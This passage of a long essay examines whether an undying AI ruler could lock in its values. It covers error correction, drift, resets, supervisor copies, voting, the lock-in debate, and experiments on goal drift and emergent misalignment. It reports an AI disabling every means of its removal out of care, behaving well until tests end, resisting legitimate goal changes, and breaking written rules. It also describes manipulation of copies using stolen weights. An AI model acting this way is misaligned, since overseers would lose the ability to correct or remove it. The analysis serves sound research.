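Computers store an AI's weights as bits, 0s and 1s, and hardware faults or cosmic rays occasionally flip one. The simplest form of error correction is to store every bit several times and regularly reset all the copies to the majority value. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, relies partly on this technique. It argues that once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, an institution run by AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years.

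Finnveden worked through an example in a 2022 forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*. He assumed that a bit in computer memory has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each day. A single unprotected bit would then have only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without a flip. If the computer kept five copies of each bit and reset them daily, three of the five would have to flip on the same day to cause a lasting error. The daily probability of that is about

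10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³²,

where 10 is the number of ways to pick three copies out of five. A petabyte of data, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, would have a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without a single error. Over the model's thousand years, the risk of any error would be about one in ten billion.

Extra copies in one building would not survive an earthquake, so Finnveden also imagined storing the data at five sites. Even if each site had a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day and took a day to replace, the data would have a 99.96% chance of lasting a billion years. The two precautions together require 25 times the storage. When a commenter worried about the cost, Finnveden replied that a civilisation could reserve these precautions for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

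The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently and that someone keeps supplying electricity and new hardware. A world war or a determined saboteur could make both assumptions false, and Forethought accepts that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy every copy. But those events would end the AI's rule rather than gradually change its weights.

By this standard, human dynasties copy their rulers very badly. A son gets half his father's genes and none of his memories. Adoption copies nothing, and a ruler can only look for someone who already resembles him. Trajan could not pass on what he had learned by living under Domitian. Forethought suggests that a group of people might therefore prefer an AI that only roughly shared their values to a long line of human heirs. As an invented example of how small losses accumulate, if each human handover preserved 95% of a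 founder's aims, only 8% would remain after 50 handovers. An AI that captured just 80% of those aims, with no further handovers, would be more faithful than the human line from the fifth handover onwards. In practice, nobody can measure aims this precisely.

### Same weights, different conduct

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but as Forethought points out, it does not stop a program from changing as it correctly processes new information. A ruler has to keep learning about new technologies, new enemies and the effects of its own policies. If an AI's goals were separate from the rest of its thinking, it could learn all this without risk to them. But human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if an AI's values were similar, new experience could shift them. Even a fixed goal depends on concepts whose meaning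 can change. An AI told to keep employment high would have to decide what counted as employment once machines did most of the work.

Chance also affects what a model does. *Agent Identity Evals* notes that the same query, with the same memory, can produce different outputs. Developers can reduce this randomness, but they can't give instances in different ministries the same experiences.

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) tested how much experience affects an agent's behaviour. They ran fifty agents on a single model and let them talk on three simulated social platforms. Each agent had a persona, which was a fixed written description of its character, and kept its own memory file. They then swapped either the personas or the memories within twenty pairs of agents. Either swap moved an agent's measured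 behaviour about 60% of the way towards the other agent's, and memories had a slightly larger effect than personas.

Two agents with identical weights can therefore behave quite differently because they remember different things. In the same experiment, however, 32 of 37 society-wide measures stayed stable across ten runs of the same world. The swaps changed personality and social habits, which may shift more easily than an AI's deepest aims.

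Those agents had different personas from the start, but identical agents can also diverge. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) summarises an experiment by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami in which identical agents developed different behaviour, emotions and personalities by communicating in a group. In *OpenLife* (2026), Masumori, Doi and colleagues ran six agents for about twelve weeks and let each one edit files describing who it was and how it should act. The system loaded these files whenever the agent woke, so each agent helped to write its own future instructions. The six became distinct individuals, but the designers kept changing the system during the run, so it was not a controlled experiment.

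An AI ruler that kept notes like these could drift from its original aims even if its weights never changed. After ten years, the instance in the finance ministry would remember bankers' arguments, and the one in the agriculture ministry would remember farmers' arguments. Each might believe it was still pursuing the original aims.

### Restarts, resets and supervisors

To limit this kind of drift, Forethought proposes giving the most power to instances that have changed the least. When a hard case came up, the state would start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needed to know, and follow its ruling. A fresh copy has done no earlier work that could have changed its values. The state could also start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them discuss it. If their verdicts depended on the order, the state would know not to trust them.

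A fresh judge also lacks everything the ruler has learned since taking office. If the original dated from 2100 and the case arose in 2600, the judge might need to study five centuries of history, which could change its values much as living through them would. Whoever chose what to tell it would strongly influence the verdict.

Restarts also raise the question of what counts as drift. One of Forethought's tests gives a less-informed copy a short, faithful summary of what a more-informed copy wants. If the less-informed copy is confident that the other has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the values have probably drifted. This would catch a ruler that had slowly talked itself into using torture, but it could also block moral progress. If Pius IX had read a faithful summary of the 1965 declaration on religious freedom, he would probably have concluded that the bishops had drifted. Forethought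 acknowledges that its methods could prevent changes that come from reflection and that many people would want to keep.

For everyday work, the state could frequently reset instances to a version that engineers had thoroughly tested. This would give drift less time to build up, and engineers would only have to test the AI's behaviour over short periods. But each reset would erase what the instance had learned. That might not matter for an instance that issued fishing licences, but it would cripple one negotiating a treaty over ten years. The negotiator could keep its notes, but the memory swaps by Alisch and colleagues suggest that the notes might also preserve any changes in its behaviour. Resets could also wrong the AI, if it has interests that matter morally.

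If an instance needed long experience, copies with less experience could supervise it. An instance doing research might spend months on a new design, then need approval from copies that had spent much less time on it. The supervisors would not understand every decision, but they could block catastrophic ones. But the ruler would learn more slowly, because it could act only on ideas it could justify to a copy that knew less. Engineers might also inspect an instance's internal calculations for signs of changed goals, though nobody knows how well this will work on future systems. Testing alone would not be enough, because no test can reproduce a century of government in advance, and an instance that had turned bad might behave well until it met a situation its testers could not imitate.

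A supervisor with the same weights may also miss the mistakes it would have made itself. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of picking the best of twelve answers that one strong model had written. Having the model score its own answers worked almost no better than taking the most common answer, and it did worse on a set of olympiad problems. Choosing by agreement among different models worked better.

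### What a majority vote can fix

Forethought also suggests putting important decisions to a vote among many instances with slightly different backgrounds, to remove drift that is effectively random. Suppose nine instances vote on a decision, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least five of them err together. The probability of that is

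Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(9−*k*), for *k* from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.09%,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* instances err. The vote makes a mistake about 110 times less likely. But if the 10% comes from a flaw that all nine share, they all err on the same decisions, and the risk stays at 10%.

Real instances would probably have both kinds of error. The table shows what happens if one percentage point of each instance's risk comes from a shared flaw.

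| Source of each instance's 10% risk | Wrong majority among 9 | Wrong majority among 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 0.09% | Practically zero |
| One point shared, the rest independent | 1.06% | 1.00% |
| A shared flaw only | 10% | 10% |

Even a small shared flaw soon accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, and extra voters cannot reduce it. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth. If *N* voters have a correlation of ρ between any two of them, they are worth

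*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine instances are worth 1.8 independent voters, and a thousand are worth only two.

Voting among samples from one model can still help a great deal. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a study in which taking the majority answer raised a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. The model often reached the right answer and made different mistakes when it didn't. But as more samples vote, the majority settles on the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. A vote therefore corrects a ruler's occasional mistakes but not the ones it makes consistently.

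A state could instead give the votes to models from different developers, but they share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. These were factual questions with known answers, whereas people disputing a ruler's values have no answer key to show them that every model is wrong.

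### An argument that fools every copy

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a harder problem in the forum discussion. He imagined a civilisation that has permanently committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument exploits a reasoning flaw widespread in the civilisation, and the new design is optimised for something else.

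None of the remedies reliably catches this mistake. If every instance has the flaw, a vote only confirms the argument. A fresh copy of the original has the flaw too, and will probably accept the argument once it hears it. Supervisors who check the reasoning may also be convinced. A search for changed goals might find nothing wrong, because every instance still cares about pleasure.

An enemy who stole the weights could search for such an argument by trying millions on a private copy until one worked, then present it to every ministry at the same time. Human rulers can also be manipulated, but a conspirator cannot practice on a copy of the emperor, and flattery that works on one emperor may fail on the next.

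Finnveden broadly agreed with Dai. He suggested that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AIs review it. He thought open-minded people with plenty of time would be unlikely to stay wrong for ever. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on reviewers who think differently from one another, and copying an AI does not provide them. Finnveden also raised the option of being "unreasonably conservative" and letting no AI do anything resembling philosophy, though he thought this seemed a bad idea. Dai doubted this would work, because new technologies often raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely.

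Stopping technological progress as well would remove most of the need to learn. Forethought is especially confident that a civilisation willing to stagnate could keep its values stable for millions of years. More generally, it thinks it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, but admits it cannot rule out every possible source. Stagnation is a serious drawback for the defender of benevolent rule, because a ruler that refused to learn could keep its good intentions while becoming steadily worse at acting on them.

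### Copying the first choice

All these remedies use the original AI as the standard, so at best they keep the ruler as it was at the start. A reset would correct an instance that had become cruel if the original was good. But if the original was cruel, supervisors would report any kindness an instance developed as a fault, and a reset would remove it.

Hereditary and adoptive succession copied rulers so poorly that good emperors often had bad heirs, but bad emperors could also have better ones, as the Tianqi Emperor did. Exact copying would prevent both kinds of change, so everything would depend on the choice of the original. Error correction cannot improve that choice, because it only restores what engineers first stored. Forethought treats building an AI with the intended values as a separate problem. It expects that people could solve this problem with enough time and effort, but nobody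 has solved it yet.

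## Arguments that an undying ruler would fix one set of values for good

Exact copying would preserve an AI ruler's first values, including any mistakes, so it matters how long such a ruler could stay in power. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that it could last for millions of years. They argue only that AI will make this possible and leave open whether anyone will do it.

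### What lock-in means

Finnveden and his co-authors say a feature of society is locked in at a particular time if its long-run form is notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. The version that concerns rulers is global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much narrower range, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. Uncertainty here means what would be uncertain to an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and can predict everything except effectively random events, such as the weather.

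Society can keep changing after lock-in. An AI ruler devoted to economic growth might rewrite its laws every decade and still never aim at anything but growth. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as making key aspects of civilisation almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this wording because whether a change is possible depends on who would be making it. A ruler might be able to give up its aims at any moment but never want to. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, treats such rulers as central cases of lock-in.

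The definition does not distinguish a society that hastily freezes today's opinions from one that has thought about its values for so long that it is unlikely to change them, though it remains willing to. This is an acknowledged drawback.

### Removing the causes of change

Past governments have changed because of invasion, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AI could remove all four causes.

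Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also change a country without conquering it, as when Japan, which had almost entirely given up guns, rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign powers that could conquer or change it. MacAskill adds that even rival states might keep their positions indefinitely if technology made defence much easier than attack.

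As people age and die, leaders with different ideas take over and, in democracies, new voters replace old ones. An AI would not age, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins.

New technology can favour some values over others. Agriculture brought large groups of people together and encouraged hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. These shifts in values would end once people had invented every major technology. They might stop mattering sooner if one ruler were already so dominant that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it.

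Many rebellions succeed because soldiers and police join them or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers and police, nobody essential to the government could defect, and a ruler with overwhelming force could defeat everyone else. Such a ruler could also afford to watch its subjects closely. Finnveden and his co-authors note that renting eight advanced AI chips, which together may match or exceed the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person all year would cost about $88,000. The price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade, and thirty more years at that rate would cut the cost to about $400.

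The paper expresses confidence that engineers can preserve a record of the ruler's values and that a dominant ruler can defend itself. It expresses less confidence that engineers can build AI systems that have the intended values and keep them while learning about the world.

They do think this task is easier than making every kind of advanced AI safe. Systems of roughly human ability would be enough, and a dominant ruler could ban less trustworthy competitors, so its own systems could be slow and expensive. If engineers failed anyway, Finnveden and his co-authors think AI systems with unintended values would probably rule, and they would not expect a return to ordinary human politics.

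The argument also depends on the ruler having no serious rivals. An AI that governed only Portugal would still have to guard against foreign armies, and its subjects could see how people lived in Spain.

### Caplan's warning and the uploaded Stalin

The economist Bryan Caplan regarded the death of leaders as one of the main reasons totalitarian states had not done even more harm. In extracts from his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), published by Econlib (2005), he pointed out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao's death. Caplan asked whether such regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck.

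He thought a totalitarian state faces a dilemma. It needs heirs who believe in it, so it has to protect them from outside influences. But if it cuts itself off while freer countries exist, it falls dangerously far behind them. He concluded that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession", and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

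An undying ruler would solve the problem of succession completely. Its defenders value this feature most because a good ruler like Marcus Aurelius would never give way to a Commodus. Caplan fears it because it would also keep a reformer like Deng from replacing a ruler like Mao. Both are reasonable because they have different rulers in mind.

In his chapter, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country is left. These are guesses, and they did not greatly alarm him. He wrote in a 2008 Econlib post that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. But the gap between 0.1% and 25% shows how much Caplan relies on rival countries to end bad regimes.

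Caplan thought that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. Sandberg estimated that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule. These claims are compatible because Sandberg measured how long dictators stay in power, while Caplan was writing about what their regimes believed. A coup can replace a dictator with a colleague who holds the same views, and a successor who reverses those views can come to power after a natural death. Stalin and Mao both died in office after decades in power, and big changes followed.

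MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AI to imitate him very closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill argues that such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if there were no outside interference.

Stalin is an awkward choice for this example because he had many of his closest colleagues shot, and each copy of him might have wanted to be the one in charge. Finnveden and his co-authors argue more generally that copies of one human mind could come into conflict, since people partly want things for themselves and each copy could pursue its own happiness. Partly for this reason, they expect newly designed AI systems to make more stable rulers than uploaded people.

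A ruler could achieve permanent rule in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who can probably hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, the first seven would total 1,270 years.

But the plan has to succeed at every stage. Suppose, for illustration, that each stage had a 90% chance of success. The chance of completing all seven would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and if the same risk continued at later stages, the regime would eventually fall. If the risk of failure instead started at 10% and halved at each stage, the chance that the regime never fell would be about 81%. Early success therefore would not guarantee permanence, because the rulers would also have to reduce their risks quickly.

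A good ruler would also have reasons to try to lock in its values. MacAskill points out that failing to do so might seem reckless, because a fascist regime could take over later. A kind and sensible AI could reason the same way and, out of care for its subjects, disable every means of removing it.

### Good intentions and mistaken values

Even a ruler that always meant well could do lasting harm by keeping the moral opinions of the time when it was built. In 1688 four settlers at Germantown in Pennsylvania wrote a protest against slavery and sent it to their fellow Quakers, who set it aside. Philadelphia's Quakers did not ban their members from owning slaves until 1776. If engineers had built an AI ruler in 1688 to follow what most respectable people believed, it would probably have regarded the protest as an eccentric mistake. Jefferson argued that no generation may bind the next, but he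 enslaved more than 600 people during his life.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists abolitionism, democracy, feminism and universal human rights among the important new ideas of the last thousand years. Animal rights and environmentalism gained support mostly in the last hundred. Most people alive now would not want a well-meaning ruler in the year 1000 to have made the values of that time permanent. Moral opinion is very unlikely to have stopped needing correction in the same century that people learned to make it permanent.

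The same paper also lists fascism and state communism among the new ideas of the last century. A ruler that fixed the better values of 1900 might have spared the world both, so openness to change has drawbacks too. But people could defeat fascism and abandon Soviet communism because neither had become permanent. They could not correct a mistake in a permanent ruler's values this way.

A defender could reply that engineers should give the ruler a general aim, such as treating everyone fairly, instead of a list of current opinions. This would help, since a general aim leaves room to learn. But Jefferson endorsed the general principle that all men are created equal and did not apply it to the people he owned. If only the ruler can decide what fairness requires, a mistaken interpretation could last as long as a mistaken list.

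### Whether progress waits for funerals

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth usually wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If it does, progress could slow or stop once people live indefinitely or can choose the values of those who come after them. He expects most future beings to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers. A ruler could then design subjects who approved of it, so it would not need to watch or threaten them.

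The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's claim about science in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They compared research fields in which an eminent life scientist had died prematurely with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive. Like Jones and Olken's study of national leaders, theirs used deaths to separate a leader's influence from other causes of change.

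After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, and researchers who had not worked with the star published more. In their 2015 working paper, which covered 452 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase at 8.6%. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were especially likely to be highly cited. While the star lived, outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge the field's leadership. Azoulay and colleagues conclude in the working paper that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long".

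This partly supports Planck. The benefit came from outsiders who had stayed away while the star was alive, and who were not necessarily young. The increase was also modest, and must be weighed against the collaborators' lost work. An undying AI ruler is more like a star who never dies than like an ageless population. Its subjects would still have children with new opinions, but nobody who held those opinions could replace it. An unchecked ruler could also discourage rivals more forcefully than a leading scientist who controls grants and journals, because it would control the courts and the police.

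New generations may help moral opinion change, but it can also change without them. American support for same-sex marriage grew so quickly between the 1990s and the 2010s that generational replacement is unlikely to explain all of it, so many people must have changed their minds. An undying ruler could change its mind too, if its subjects could argue with it freely and it had some reason to listen.

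### Immortal things that change

Robin Hanson denies that immortality implies fixed values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his reply to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly, as people's values do during their lives. He adds that software is also immortal, yet people keep changing what it does until it becomes unusable.

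Hanson also denies that immortality would let one ruler take over the world, since a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. He thinks MacAskill's argument requires a single AI to become far more capable than everyone else very quickly, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he expects an Earth-based power to meet alien competitors in about a billion years, though that is too distant to reassure anyone living under a bad ruler.

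Finnveden and his co-authors can answer part of this objection. Firms and nations change largely because their members die, disagree and face rivals, and a dominant AI ruler might have none of these problems. But Finnveden and his co-authors cannot fully answer Hanson's doubt that engineers can separate an AI's values from the rest of its thinking, because they are least sure of that step in their own argument.

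In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson suggests that an undying order might decay without adopting new values. As programmers add features to a large software system, its parts come to depend on each other and each change gets harder to make. Eventually they usually discard the system and write a new one. Legal codes also become tangled, though rulers sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms tend to grow more slowly. Hanson asks whether world government would decay too, since it would have no competitors to replace it.

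Studies disagree about whether states weaken with age. Hanson cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and others, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged, whereas Arbesman found no such effect among empires. If an AI ruler did decay, its rule might collapse, and its values would then not be permanent. But with no rival to exploit its weakness, it could instead govern badly for a very long time while its aims stayed the same.

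### A ruler that keeps improving

Some optimists accept that one person or AI could hold power permanently but expect that ruler's values to improve. They argue that past rulers were cruel mostly because they were afraid, greedy or badly informed. Nobles exploited serfs for income, and kings killed rivals who might otherwise have killed them. A completely secure ruler with vast wealth and honest advice would have no such motives. It could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and it would have centuries to reconsider its mistakes. These optimists also think few people would choose to make themselves unable to change their minds.

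This is a serious argument, because fear and scarcity do explain much historical cruelty. MacAskill agrees that a world dictator might reflect at length or give up power. But he thinks a dictator would be less likely to reflect, since moral progress often depends on having to justify one's views to people who disagree, and a dictator need never meet them. He also expects people who seize such power to be more sadistic and narcissistic than average.

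Chinese history offers little support for the optimists' prediction that a secure ruler would keep listening. The emperor Xuanzong governed well for more than twenty years, then stopped listening when he seemed most secure. The optimists can answer that he was never fully safe and that his officials had reasons to deceive him. Their prediction is hard to test because no historical ruler has had the complete security they describe.

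The argument also concerns human psychology, and an AI might have no fear or greed to lose. Nothing guarantees that it would want to reconsider its aims. If it did, its subjects would have to judge whether the change was an improvement or drift, and they could do nothing if they thought it was drift.

### A guardian of change

Some kinds of permanence would protect people. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that securing basic human rights for a very long time might be good, and that some stability may be needed to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. They propose an institution that resists all changes except those made through processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

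MacAskill's 2022 book describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He hoped for a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which people in a safe and stable world would debate what kind of future they wanted. Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any central power strong enough to protect this debate and limit competition between nations could itself fix the world's values. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far.

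An AI guardian could leave taxes, schools and foreign policy to elected governments, and act only against people who tried to end elections, silence critics or seize permanent power. This would give up most of what attracts people to benevolent rule, because voters could still elect foolish leaders and each new government could still abandon its predecessor's plans.

But the guardian would still rule within its narrow task. It would have to decide whether banning an extremist party protected free choice or destroyed it, and nobody could appeal its decision. Turkey's army, which regarded itself as the guardian of a secular republic, overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980.

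Germany's constitution is a milder example. It forbids amendments that remove the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, and a constitutional court can strike down laws that violate it. But the judges serve single twelve-year terms, so new people regularly reconsider what those principles mean. An undying ruler would keep its first interpretation unless it chose to change it.

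Voters could instead be allowed to dismiss the guardian by a slow procedure. Norway's parliament, for example, can vote on a constitutional amendment only after an election has followed the proposal. A similar delay would protect the guardian from a brief panic and still let people remove it if it became oppressive. But two determined majorities could also dismiss it and vote to end elections. Only a guardian that voters could not dismiss would be able to prevent this, and it could also prevent them from correcting its mistakes.

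## Experiments on whether AI models keep their values

The argument for lock-in depends on an AI ruler keeping its aims while it learns about the world. In 2025 and 2026 researchers ran much narrower tests of whether current models keep their goals and character through a long task, a long conversation or one round of retraining. They also trained models on other models' output, to see what a successor might pick up from its predecessor.

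### Goals during long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models each manage a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before anything else, told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. In each simulated quarter, the model traded shares while receiving news articles and investor emails that argued for the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

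To measure goal drift, the researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = *φ*₀ − *φ*₁.

Here *φ* is the share of the available money that the model invested in line with its assigned goal, either without pressure (*φ*₀) or under pressure (*φ*₁). A model that invested 80% of the money this way without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

When the prompt only stated a profit goal, the models ended with drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. They kept to an emissions goal better, scoring between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that the stated goal was the model's only one and that it should ignore the other goal. The messages that were most effective at causing drift appealed to the helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty that developers train into models, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. An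 appeal to an AI ruler's conscience might therefore draw it away from its goals more easily than a blunt demand.

In a harder test, the models were told to pursue the opposite goal for a while, as a stepping stone, and then return to the real one. A ruler that rations food during a war faces a similar task when the war ends. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). But in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold.

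Most models drifted much less when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, so the length of the task was not the main cause of drift. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew as the nonsense accumulated. They took this as suggestive evidence that models copy patterns in their own past behaviour. An AI ruler would have a very long history of its own behaviour to copy.

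Newer models drifted far less in the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B with a clearer prompt. None drifted over 30 quarters of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations.

That stability proved fragile when the researchers had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already led away from its goal, and showed them the full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Versions that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the tests. An instance of an AI ruler that took over a corrupted instance's files might likewise continue its policies, even if the two had identical weights.

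Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would accept a legitimate change of goal. When they rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters, the GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but the standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A state that amended its AI ruler's constitution could therefore find that the ruler kept to its old habits despite the new text. But some apparent drift in these tests came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini's drift in the takeover test disappeared once the prompt made clear that the model had to reinvest its existing holdings too.

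A goal assigned to a model can conflict with the values it acquired in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on twelve programming tasks. Each model was given a written rule that favoured one value over another, and the code contained comments against the rule. When the rule put speed above security, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it almost never broke the rule. Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry in some tests, while Grok Code Fast 1 dropped a rule that protected privacy when given comments that anonymous data was less useful.

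Defenders of AI rule can take some encouragement from these results, because two of the three models held on to protective values more firmly than to their written orders. But the results are also a concern for a state that relies on a written charter to restrain its ruler, because someone might get the ruler to break the charter by inventing a threat to a value it holds more firmly. The experiment covered only three pairs of values, in small programs that forced a choice between them.

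Much longer runs suggest that failure can be sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a "meltdown" and rarely recovers. Meltdowns are not clearly linked to how full the model's working memory is. They are a loss of competence rather than of good intentions, but they would still harm an AI ruler's subjects.

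An agent's memories can also change its conduct abruptly. In one set of tests in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models without stored memories took no unsafe actions, but some did once they could draw on records of past successes and failures. In a simulated service job, particular incidents could set off the change. *SEABench* (2026) extends this work to agents that rewrite their own instructions and memories, and tests whether they become unsafe through ordinary work, without anyone attacking them.

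### Character during long conversations

Developers train chat models to behave like a helpful assistant, but a model can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes while it produces text. They used the difference between the average activations for the assistant and those for the other roles to measure how assistant-like a model was at any moment.

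The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 in each of four subject areas. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to the assistant when they helped with coding or writing. They moved away when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). In one conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

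The drift looked more like a reaction to the user than a gradual deterioration. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale. Lu and colleagues also limited the drift by keeping the model's activations within their normal range. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the model's character, without lowering its scores on ability tests. An AI ruler's engineers could use the same method if they had access to its internal workings.

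Models can also drift without a human user. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the character of LLaMA-2-70B changed significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Instances of an AI ruler in different ministries would talk to one another for far more than eight rounds.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used a real coding session with 1,242 user messages rather than simulated chats. They stopped the session at 12 points and asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. They compared the answers with those the same models gave after meaningless filler of the same length. On a scale from 0 (not at all assistant-like) to 3, 17 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the coding session than after the filler.

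When Ding and colleagues extended the study to 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. Its size depended heavily on which AI model scored it, and five such judges disagreed even on its average direction. Tests added in September 2026 showed that the newest models are not all stable by this measure. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

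The measure provides little evidence about values, though. The models mostly became more willing to state preferences, and saying that it likes Python, for example, does not make a model dangerous. Their answers to questions about their identity barely changed, and a reminder of about 78 tokens returned nearly all of them to their usual manner. If drift in an AI ruler's aims were this easy to reverse, its engineers could correct it, but nobody has shown that it would be.

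### What narrow retraining can change

Retraining changes the weights themselves, and it can change much more than its designers intend. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. In some answers to questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

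Other narrow material can have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on harmful material about medicine, finance or sports, sampling eight answers to each of 168 prompts on other subjects. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Most answers were still acceptable, so a ruler that had changed this much might issue many sound orders before anyone noticed the change.

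Domingues and colleagues compared eight open models under the same conditions. They fine-tuned each one on 13 harmful datasets and then tested it for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of its training. If *r* is how often a model behaved badly before training and *r*′ how often it did so afterwards, they measured the change as

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

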